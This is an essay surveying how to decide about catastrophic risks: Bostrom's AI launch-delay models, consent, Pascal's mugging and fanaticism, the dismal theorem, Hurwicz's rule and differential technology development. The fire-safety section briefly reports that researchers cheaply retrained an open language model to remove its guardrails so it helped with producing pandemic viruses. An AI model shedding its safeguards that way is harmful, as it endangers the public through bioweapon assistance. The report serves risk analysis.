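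Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens when the damage from a disaster would be large and would grow in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology offers bigger benefits, but its misuse would also do more harm, so it becomes more important to learn about the danger first.

This result depends on the link between productivity and damage. It wouldn't apply to extinction, where the loss is the same however productive the technology was. The model also assumes that years without a disaster are evidence of safety. That is reasonable for misuse, which can happen at any time, but less so for an AI system that becomes dangerous only above some level of ability. Years of safe experience with weaker systems might then create false confidence about stronger ones.

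Bostrom often recommends hurrying to develop a technology that Acemoglu and Lensman would introduce gradually, largely because their models leave out different things. Bostrom's model doesn't include disasters that people survive and learn from, and Acemoglu and Lensman's doesn't include sick people who die while they wait for the technology.

### People the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight to future generations, and in 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk. His new paper leaves those generations out. Bostrom posted it on LessWrong, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that people in any earlier century could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. If they had, he argued, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

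Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some influence within a more complicated view, though it is not the whole truth about ethics, and that its implications are worth working out. He added that the person-affecting view is closer to how governments behave than a view that counts all possible future people equally, since governments spend far more on their current citizens and leave large debts to later ones. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

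Habryka's distinction greatly changes the results. Another reader recalculated the best delay for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. People alive today could still expect to live more than 1,000 years on average, but at the model's death rate about a quarter of them would die before the launch.

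*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends giving priority to people alive today. It argues that people can predict only short-term consequences with much reliability, and that policymakers should be reluctant to impose concrete harm on living people for speculative benefits. This is a good argument against most claims about the distant future. Extinction is an exception, as Habryka pointed out, because it is easy to predict its main long-term effect, which is that there will be no people.

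### A gamble that many people might refuse

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's limits. If someone asked them what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. An advocate of a quick launch might reply that people are confused about what they really want, a reply that Häggström considers an unattractive form of paternalism.

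Bostrom offers no survey to support his guess, though people do accept similar risks in more familiar settings. Patients agree to heart bypass surgery with a 1 or 2% chance of dying, often to gain far less than 1,000 years. But he also says that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. He allows for this reluctance only mildly, by giving additional years of life diminishing value. Someone with 40 years left and the preferences he assumes would accept the toss if winning extended their remaining lifespan to about 102 years.

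The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. He also conceded that people may well quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, as Kulveit feared.

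Life expectancy is an average, so it doesn't show how years of life are distributed, which can matter to people. One reader noted that Bostrom's simplest model would also justify killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model measures only the effect on life expectancy, that many people care about equality of outcomes, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance.

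Another reader asked what would happen if only billionaires received the longer lives. There are about 3,000 of them, so average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest risk worth taking would be about one in 78,000. In a less extreme case, where a tenth of humanity received the treatment, the average would be 176 years and the highest risk worth taking would be 77%. Judging risks by average life expectancy could therefore justify a huge risk to everyone for the benefit of a small minority. This is a stronger objection to using the average than to the assumption that treatments would spread.

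The calculation also depends on how bad failure would be. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher risk tolerable. Some readers were more worried about survivors living in permanent servitude. The model counts failure only as the loss of future years, so including a fate worse than death would lower the tolerable risk.

### Consent and the veto

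Häggström's most serious complaint is that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests an elitist attitude. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that an analysis of the trade-offs can help people decide without settling who should decide. A patient, for example, presumably has the final say about surgery but may still want someone to work out the odds. Bostrom also expects the decision about AI to come from processes that are far from ideal.

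That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison gives Häggström some support. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the disease will be fatal. And a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed launch would kill everyone who had refused it.

The requirements for consent are much harder to specify when a decision affects everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström compares the problem to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which could also affect nearly everyone on Earth. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that people who cannot opt out have not given informed consent. But giving everyone that right would let any one person stop the project, so Häggström rejects the medical model of consent. In 2026 he wrote that even he might consider the resulting ban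 "a bit much", and suggested that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Majority approval would be far more legitimate than a decision by a few company heads, but it would not be consent in Hansson's sense. If 60% of people voted for a launch, the other 40% would still face death against their will. People's interests would also differ. According to Bostrom, people who are old, ill or poor generally gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and cannot wait as long, while healthy young people do better with a later one.

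A vote against launching would also impose a delay on people who disagreed. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 20% risk for a chance of a cure, and nobody has asked that person to consent to waiting. Häggström could answer that exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one, which is also the assumption behind the rules about surgery. Bostrom's models cannot reflect that distinction, because they count a death from disease and a death caused by AI in the same way.

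## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Bostrom's 2026 calculation counts only people alive today. Counting everyone who might ever live makes extinction look far worse, and can make even a tiny risk of it look intolerable.

Suppose a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, a figure that Häggström thinks decision-makers must take very seriously. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, assuming a population of a billion for another billion years and lives of about a century. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake instead of 8 billion, the same risk has an expected toll of 10 billion lives, more than the world's present population. Anyone who took this figure literally would let seven billion people die to remove the risk, provided the survivors could keep humanity going.

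Some of Bostrom's other estimates of the number of future people include those living in distant galaxies or as computer simulations. These estimates are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström suspects that crossing a street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, since a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. A person who acted on these estimates would therefore have to avoid most everyday activities. Häggström prefers to leave future generations out of his arguments about AI, because he thinks the danger to people alive now is reason enough to act.

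### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) quotes his reasoning: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." Eternal life in heaven is infinitely good, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so the bet is worth more than any earthly pleasure. The standard objection is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe in the wrong god or believe out of self-interest.

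Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) replaces the infinite reward in Pascal's wager with a very large finite one. A stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the "Seventh Dimension". If the money would otherwise buy one happy day, handing it over has the higher expected value at any probability above one in 10¹⁸. If the victim thinks the probability is lower than that, the stranger will promise more happy days.

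One response is to trust the stranger less as the promise grows, since someone who offers ten times as much may be less than a tenth as likely to deliver it. This is sensible with muggers, but it doesn't work for every unlikely outcome with high stakes. An asteroid, for example, does not become less likely to hit the Earth when more people live there.

Many people refuse to act on the figure of 10 billion expected deaths because it reminds them of the mugger. The probability is a guess, and the number of future people is so large that almost any guess leads to the same decision. But the comparison is a little unfair, since a probability of one in a million is far higher than one in 10¹⁸, and people do take precautions against one-in-a-million dangers.

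### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty also arises for people who don't calculate expected values. They imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on.

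| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks well worth making, but a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* adds that the person could have had a better than 99% chance of living ten billion years by stopping earlier.

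Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks any sure good, however large, below a chance of some vast enough prize, however small the chance. This is roughly what most philosophers now call fanaticism. A timid theory sometimes rejects a slightly lower chance of a larger prize, no matter how much larger the prize is. On a non-transitive theory, each gamble in a sequence can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

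The proof is short. If a theory isn't timid, a larger prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Enough slight falls bring the probability as close to zero as anyone likes. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. Without transitivity, a decision-maker can end up paying to go round in a circle, as Stefánsson's pesticide regulator did. Expected-value reasoning is reckless unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

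A limit of this kind seems reasonable for one person's lifespan. Suppose that *y* more years of life are worth *y*/(*y* + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The sixth trade raises the expected value from 0.985 to 0.993, but the seventh would lower it slightly, so the person stops after six, with a 99.4% chance of living another million years.

A limit is harder to defend when the prize is other people's lives, because the millionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid theory might rank it at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. In a second raffle, the chance of winning is still 10%, but a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is surely an improvement. In a third, a win has a 99% chance of saving 100,000 and a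 1% chance of saving 998. After a thousand such changes, the 1% outcome saves nobody, which leaves a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. If each change is an improvement, the final raffle is better than the first, and the timid theory ranks them wrongly.

Fanaticism, as Russell (2021) defines it in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also implies that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. Beckstead and Thomas find it especially hard to believe that badness has a limit, because another year of suffering seems as bad as the one before. People who dismiss the mugger's promise of a reward may therefore be less comfortable ignoring an equally unlikely threat.

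### A defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option. In the paper's main example, a donor can give $2,000 to either of two causes. A charity that distributes bednets would certainly use the money to prevent one death from malaria. Research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many happy simulated lives. A donor who maximises expected value should fund the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

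Wilkinson admits that most people find this absurd, but doubts that their intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that would be wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that would be wrong one time in a million. These results are good reasons to distrust the feeling that a 1% risk can be ignored, but much weaker reasons to distrust the same feeling about a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

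In a more serious argument for fanaticism, Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects it must either let some choices depend on lives in the distant past or accept something even more absurd. Consider a choice between saving ten people for certain and taking a 10% chance of saving 200. If each additional good life adds less to the value of the world than the last, the right choice can depend on how many good lives the world has already contained, including those of ancient Egyptians. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument about distant galaxies.

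But fanaticism also has troubling consequences, as Kosonen shows with a story about Satan and Pascal. Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. If it lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. He will return with the same offer every fifty years for a billion years, but the coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads. Pascal works out the expected value and accepts. He would accept however biased the coin was, because Satan can always add more planets.

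In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) holds that people can rationally respond to extreme risks in widely different ways, and that only the most uncompromising forms of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several proposals. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. This was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and reasonable men of that age ignored it. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested one in two quadrillion, though he lets people choose their own threshold within reason.

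Monton argues that because people live only once, they can't rely on the long run. Maximising expected value does well on average over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson finds this somewhat persuasive for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, since countless people make those and even fanatical ones will eventually succeed. In Kosonen's story about Satan, Pascal almost certainly loses every toss for a billion years, which shows that fanatical choices may not succeed even after many repetitions. The long-run argument fits bets on human survival even less well, since no further bets are possible after the first loss.

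Thresholds also have problems, since anyone who uses one has to decide what counts as a single outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 30. A century has roughly 877,000 hours, so the chance that the catastrophe begins in any particular hour averages about one in 26 million. Someone who applied Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold to each hour separately would therefore ignore the entire 3% risk.

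A person could instead ignore any sufficiently small chance that their own action will make the difference. This fails when many people have to act together. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth and 100,000 defence stations each have a one-in-20,000 chance of hitting it. If they all fire, the chance of at least one hit is over 99%. But an operator who followed Buffon would treat their own station's chance as zero and not fire, to save the cost of the missile.

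Another version ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each option. It avoids the problem with hours, but a clever trader could get someone who follows it to pay for something they could have kept for free.

Even a rule without these defects would give little reason to dismiss existential risk, because most estimates of the danger from AI or engineered pandemics are far above every proposed threshold. Kosonen concludes in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that the most important effects of present actions are on the far future. A single donor's chance of averting a catastrophe may well fall below the threshold, though a government's probably does not.

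### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have had a similar argument. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, which implies, under certain assumptions, that society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to insure itself against extreme warming.

The theorem depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have lost nearly everything. Economists often assume that halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. Under this assumption, the value of that dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

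It also matters how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets worse. Scientists estimate the climate's response to carbon dioxide from limited data, and they are unsure how far wrong their estimates could be. Weitzman showed that this extra uncertainty produces a "fat tail", in which outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more extreme.

Economists calculate the average value of a dollar saved for the future by multiplying its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results. The table shows this calculation for two invented distributions. Each further halving of consumption is a tenth as likely as the previous one in the thin-tailed distribution, and half as likely in the fat-tailed one.

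| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: chance | Thin tail: chance × value | Fat tail: chance | Fat tail: chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.8 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.1% | 0.064 | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| 1/1,024 | About 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | 1 in 5,120 | 205 |

With the thin tail, the products shrink and their total stays below 1. Although the fat tail is thinner than the one in Weitzman's theorem, each halving still contributes twice as much as the one before. The total therefore has no limit, and a dollar saved for the future is worth infinitely many dollars today.

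Weitzman thought there must be some limit to how bad things can get, related to the value people place on their own lives, so he did not advise spending an infinite amount. He warned that the answer depends heavily on where that limit lies. In the fat-tailed example, the products add up to about 12 if consumption cannot fall below 1/32 of its present level, and to about 409 if it can fall to 1/1,024.

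The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to very low consumption has no limit. People with such an aversion would give up nearly all their income to avoid a vanishingly small chance of losing everything, but nobody does this to prevent asteroid strikes. When he ran his own model of the climate and the economy with extreme settings, it produced a catastrophe only if a highly sensitive climate, severe damage and a failure to cut emissions coincided. Governments that saw early signs of trouble could respond.

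Nordhaus's reply removes the infinite result but does less to answer Weitzman's warning, because a finite result that rises from 12 to 409 when one uncertain assumption changes is still a poor basis for policy. Governments may also have much less time to respond to an engineered virus than to a warming climate.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even a trivial act can change the distant future. A person who helps a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which may alter when they conceive children and therefore who is alive centuries later. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves argues that people who maximise expected value can ignore such effects. Helping the stranger is no more likely than not helping to lead to the birth of a tyrant, so the possibilities cancel out.

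She worries more about cases where there are real reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Bednets save children's lives, and the effect on population growth may help or harm later generations. Similarly, research on AI safety may prevent a disaster, or it may reassure companies enough that they build dangerous systems sooner.

Habryka points out that extinction has a predictable long-term effect, but this does not settle such cases, because the effects of measures meant to prevent extinction can be as hard to foresee as those of any other action. A longtermist must also judge that the future is likely to be good on balance.

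### When risk aversion favours extinction

By expected value, a sure gain of 50 is exactly as good as an even chance of 100. Many sensible people prefer the sure gain. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a theory that permits this by giving extra weight to worse outcomes. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is

worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

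where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and the function *r* expresses a person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. For a cautious person *r*(*p*) might be *p*², so that an even chance of 100 is worth only 25.

This kind of caution does not stop the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas note that it reduces the weight on a tiny probability but leaves it above zero, so a large enough prize still compensates. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, so the mugger only has to promise a million times as much.

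The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that risk aversion can even reverse the longtermist's advice, because the long future might contain vast misery as well as vast happiness. Suppose that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +20. The cautious person, however, values survival at −100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28, and so prefers extinction. They would prefer survival only if the good future were more than about 71% likely.

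A longtermist can resist this by arguing that terrible futures are much less likely than 40%, or by trying to prevent them without giving up humanity's chance of good ones. In this argument, the deaths of 8 billion people also count for almost nothing, because they are so few compared with the number of people in the distant future. Someone who gives priority to people already alive, or who thinks it wrong to kill them whatever the consequences, will reject that. For a person who counts only those 8 billion, extinction is the worst outcome, and risk aversion is a reason for more caution.

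### How much future there is to lose

The philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that future people matter and that expected value is the right test, but he objects to the arithmetic. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives depends on humanity lasting ten million centuries. For even a one-in-a-million chance of that, the average risk of extinction would have to stay below about 1.4 in a million per century. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years far higher, at one in six.

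Suppose that the risk is the same in every century, *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With *r* at one in six, that is only five centuries' worth of human life. Now suppose that people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is

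*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth one century of human life, however dangerous the world is. If each century contains 8 billion lives, reducing the risk by one in a million saves about 48,000 expected lives. That is six times the number saved when counting only people alive today, but far below 10 billion.

The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", and that the risk will fall sharply once people learn to control their technology or settle other planets. For this reply to work, the risk would have to fall by a factor of many thousands and stay low for millions of years. Even if there is only a 0.1% chance that this happens and leads to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, the same one-in-a-million reduction in risk still saves 10 million lives in expectation. But the calculation now relies on a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous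 benefit, the kind of bet many people were already unwilling to take.

### When the risk is not tiny

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without settling any of these disputes. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, 3% for one caused by an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. An American alive today would have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

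Shulman and Thornley propose a set of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and research on AI safety. They expect these precautions to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion out of 9 billion people would kill five in nine Americans, so that reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

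The weakest figure is the estimate that the precautions would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions, they must reduce it by about 0.06 percentage points to break even, so they would fail the test if they were half as effective as Shulman and Thornley suppose. The estimate is based on a thought experiment about whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds like this one, and readers can reasonably disagree about the answer.

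The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can be based on evidence from past pandemics. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures are likely to cost.

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument is a bad guide for governments because it justifies too much. It could support cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. No democratic government could keep such a policy for long, and they argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They still think governments should pay for refuges and similar projects to the extent that voters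 want to help future generations.

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik also uses expected value to argue for caution, but rejects the popular idea that people should assume the worst until they have proof of safety. If early tests suggest that one pesticide probably causes cancer and another shows no sign of it, assuming the worst would mean restricting both equally. Tomasik would rather assign each a rough probability of causing cancer, such as 90% for the first and 40% for the second.

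He thinks much more caution is appropriate for a technology unlike any before it, such as molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. There is no hurry, because people can use it for billions of years if it works, but the harm could last indefinitely if it goes wrong. A ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of a billion years of benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of permanent failure by more than one in a hundred million.

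Unlike Shulman and Thornley's argument, this calculation relies on the distant future. In Bostrom's 2026 models, which also leave out the distant future, the best delay is often much shorter. Tomasik also accepts that careful developers must not move so slowly that reckless ones might overtake them, and he prefers agreements modelled on arms control to a race.

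## Whether to prepare for the worst while pursuing the best

People who want both the benefits of a technology and protection from its dangers often fall back on the old advice to hope for the best and prepare for the worst. Hardly anyone objects to it, partly because it leaves open how much preparation is enough and what to do when no preparation would help. There are at least three ways to make it precise, and they can lead to different decisions.

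Preparing for the worst while pursuing the best can mean paying for measures that would limit the damage, counting their cost as part of the project, and going ahead if the expected value is still positive. It can also mean setting a safety limit that a project has to meet no matter how large its benefits are.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz supplied another reading in 1951, with a rule for people who have too little evidence to assign probabilities. They score each option on its best and worst possible outcomes alone. The formula, which appears in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), is

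*H* = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

The weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how optimistic the decision-maker is. At 0 the rule is the same as maximin, and at 1 the danger has no effect on the choice.

### The worked example with preparation added

Suppose that the developer in the worked example can spend 10 on preparations that would cut the catastrophic loss from 10,000 to 1,000.

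| | If the technology proves safe | If it proves catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Build unprepared | +100 | −10,000 |
| Build prepared | +90 | −1,010 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of building prepared is

90 × (1 − *p*) − 1,010 × *p* = 90 − 1,100 × *p*

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, building has an expected value of −405 without preparations and +35 with them. Preparing raises the break-even risk from 0.99% to about 8.2%. The preparations cost 10 and save 9,000 if the catastrophe happens, so they are worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 0.11%.

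The next table compares the three readings. The safety limit allows at most a 1% chance of losing more than 500, and the developer then picks the permitted option with the highest expected value. The Hurwicz column uses an α of 0.95.

| Chance of catastrophe | Insurance | Safety limit | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Build unprepared | Build unprepared | Build prepared |
| 0.5% | Build prepared | Build prepared | Build prepared |
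| 5% | Build prepared | Do not build | Build prepared |
| 10% | Do not build | Do not build | Build prepared |

The readings lead to the same decision in only one row. At a 5% risk, a developer who thinks of preparation as insurance goes ahead, while one with a safety limit stops, though both could honestly say they had prepared for the worst.

Hurwicz's rule gives the same answer in every row because it doesn't use probabilities. With only two possible outcomes, setting α to 0.95 has the same effect as assuming a 5% risk, whatever anyone later discovers. Hurwicz meant the rule for people who have no probabilities, so they lose nothing by using it at the start. But if they later find good evidence that the danger is ten times what they feared, the rule gives them no way to use it.

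The rule also gives no weight to outcomes between the best and the worst. Suppose the technology might also cause a moderate accident that costs 500, and that a cheap safety measure would prevent this accident but not the catastrophe. The measure's cost makes both the best and worst outcomes slightly worse, which lowers the score, so someone who strictly followed Hurwicz's rule would never pay for it.

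This defect is hard to remove. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents a simplified version of Hurwicz's proof that anyone who accepts four innocent-looking assumptions must ignore the middle outcomes. Imagine three scenarios of unknown probability:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Option B | Good | Good | Bad |
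| Option C | Bad | Good | Good |

A has the same outcome in scenarios 1 and 2, and so does B, so merging the two scenarios should make no difference. A and B are then each good in one scenario and bad in the other, so without probabilities they are equally good. B and C are also equally good, because each has two good scenarios and one bad one. C is therefore no better than A, even though it is never worse and does better in scenario 2. Preferring C to A contradicts the other assumptions. One reader of the proof concluded that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the middle outcomes.

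### Preparation permits more risk

In the example, a developer who faces a 5% risk of catastrophe would build only with the preparations in place. The preparations therefore raise the chance of catastrophe from zero to 5%, but make it about a tenth as bad. This may be worthwhile, since the expected value is positive. But people who support preparedness because they expect it to make disasters rarer could end up making them more likely.

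If the catastrophe is extinction, there may be no way to soften it. If preparations cost 10 and leave the loss at 10,000, the break-even risk falls from 0.99% to 0.89%, so a developer who cites them as a reason to go ahead is making a mistake.

Money can still help by making extinction less likely. If spending 10 on safety research halved a risk of 1.5%, the expected value of building would rise from −51.5 to about +14. The developer would need good evidence that this prevention had worked, because there would be no fallback if it hadn't.

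Preparing for the worst while pursuing the best is sound advice when the preparations work, people can afford them, and they don't bring the danger closer. It suits dangers that will arrive whatever anyone does, such as storms and natural pandemics. When pursuing the best outcome could itself cause the worst one, the two goals conflict, and the advice obscures this. For example, a laboratory that makes a virus more contagious in order to study it could cause the very outbreak it prepares for. It still has to decide whether to do the work at all, which requires a rule such as expected value or Gardiner's restricted version of maximin.

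### Fire safety

Fire is a favourable test of preparing for the worst while pursuing the best, because people create the danger themselves and preparation still works well. Nielsen points out that societies control fire by protecting everything around the match, with fire-resistant materials, alarms, inspections and building codes, rather than by putting "guardrails on matches". He puts American spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion in 2014, but that figure comes from a study of the total cost of fire, including damage. Spending alone was about $270 billion, which was still about 1.6% of the country's annual output.

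Fires killed about 7,400 American civilians in 1977 and about 3,300 in 2014, although the population had grown by more than 40%. Deaths fell partly because people smoked less. Nielsen also overstates the contrast between protecting the surroundings and making the source safer. The United States has required child-resistant cigarette lighters since 1994, and government researchers found that the rule more than halved the number of fires that children under five started with lighters.

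Fire codes improved through trial and error. New York rewrote its factory laws after the Triangle shirtwaist fire killed 146 workers in 1911. Nielsen worries that institutions will respond too slowly if AI speeds up the discovery of new dangers.

He nevertheless thinks engineered pandemics call for the same approach as fire, because guardrails on AI models are too easy to remove. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available language model so that it gave far more help with producing pandemic viruses. In an emergency, a rich society might be able to afford to make the air in ordinary buildings much safer. Laboratory space secure enough for work on dangerous airborne microbes costs very roughly $1,000 a square foot, within a small multiple of the price of property in San Francisco.

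### Building the defences first

Nielsen's proposal is a form of differential technology development, an idea Bostrom introduced. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking for chances to delay technologies that increase a risk and to advance those that reduce it. A safety technology changes the dangerous one, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. A defensive technology protects people from the danger without changing it, as a vaccine does. A substitute, such as solar power, provides the same benefit with less harm.

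In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg argues that the order of inventions matters even if people eventually invent everything useful. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that arrived on European ships.

Solar power shows that deliberate effort can speed up the development of a substitute. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total quantity shipped, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90%. Cryptography is an even clearer example. A powerful enough quantum computer would break most current encryption, so cryptographers have designed replacements in advance. The American standards agency published its first standards for them in 2024, before anyone had built such a computer.

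In both cases, people understood the danger and could address it directly, which is often impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces scatter radar waves. Military censors saw no value in his work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks differential development works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are harder to predict, and AI is one of these. A safety device can also fail because people resent it. The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks in the 1960s, but the armed forces disliked them and may have set the codes to all zeros.

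Delaying the dangerous technology is usually harder than advancing the defence. According to Sandberg, bans tend to succeed when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it, as with human cloning, and none has worked completely. If ten organisations each have an independent 20% chance of funding a project, the chance that at least one does is 89%. Nine refusals therefore can't stop a dangerous virus if the tenth organisation funds it, though the same odds help a vaccine get funded.

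Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds a political condition in *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants defences that work without anyone having to trust the people in charge, because a central authority can itself be dangerous. He imagines an outbreak in 2042 of a virus that, a couple of decades earlier, would have been five times worse than COVID-19. Air filters already slow its spread, and pocket devices can detect it in a single breath. It disappears within two months, although only 60% of people follow the advice to wear a mask or stay at home. The scenario illustrates what he hopes for but isn't evidence that it would happen.

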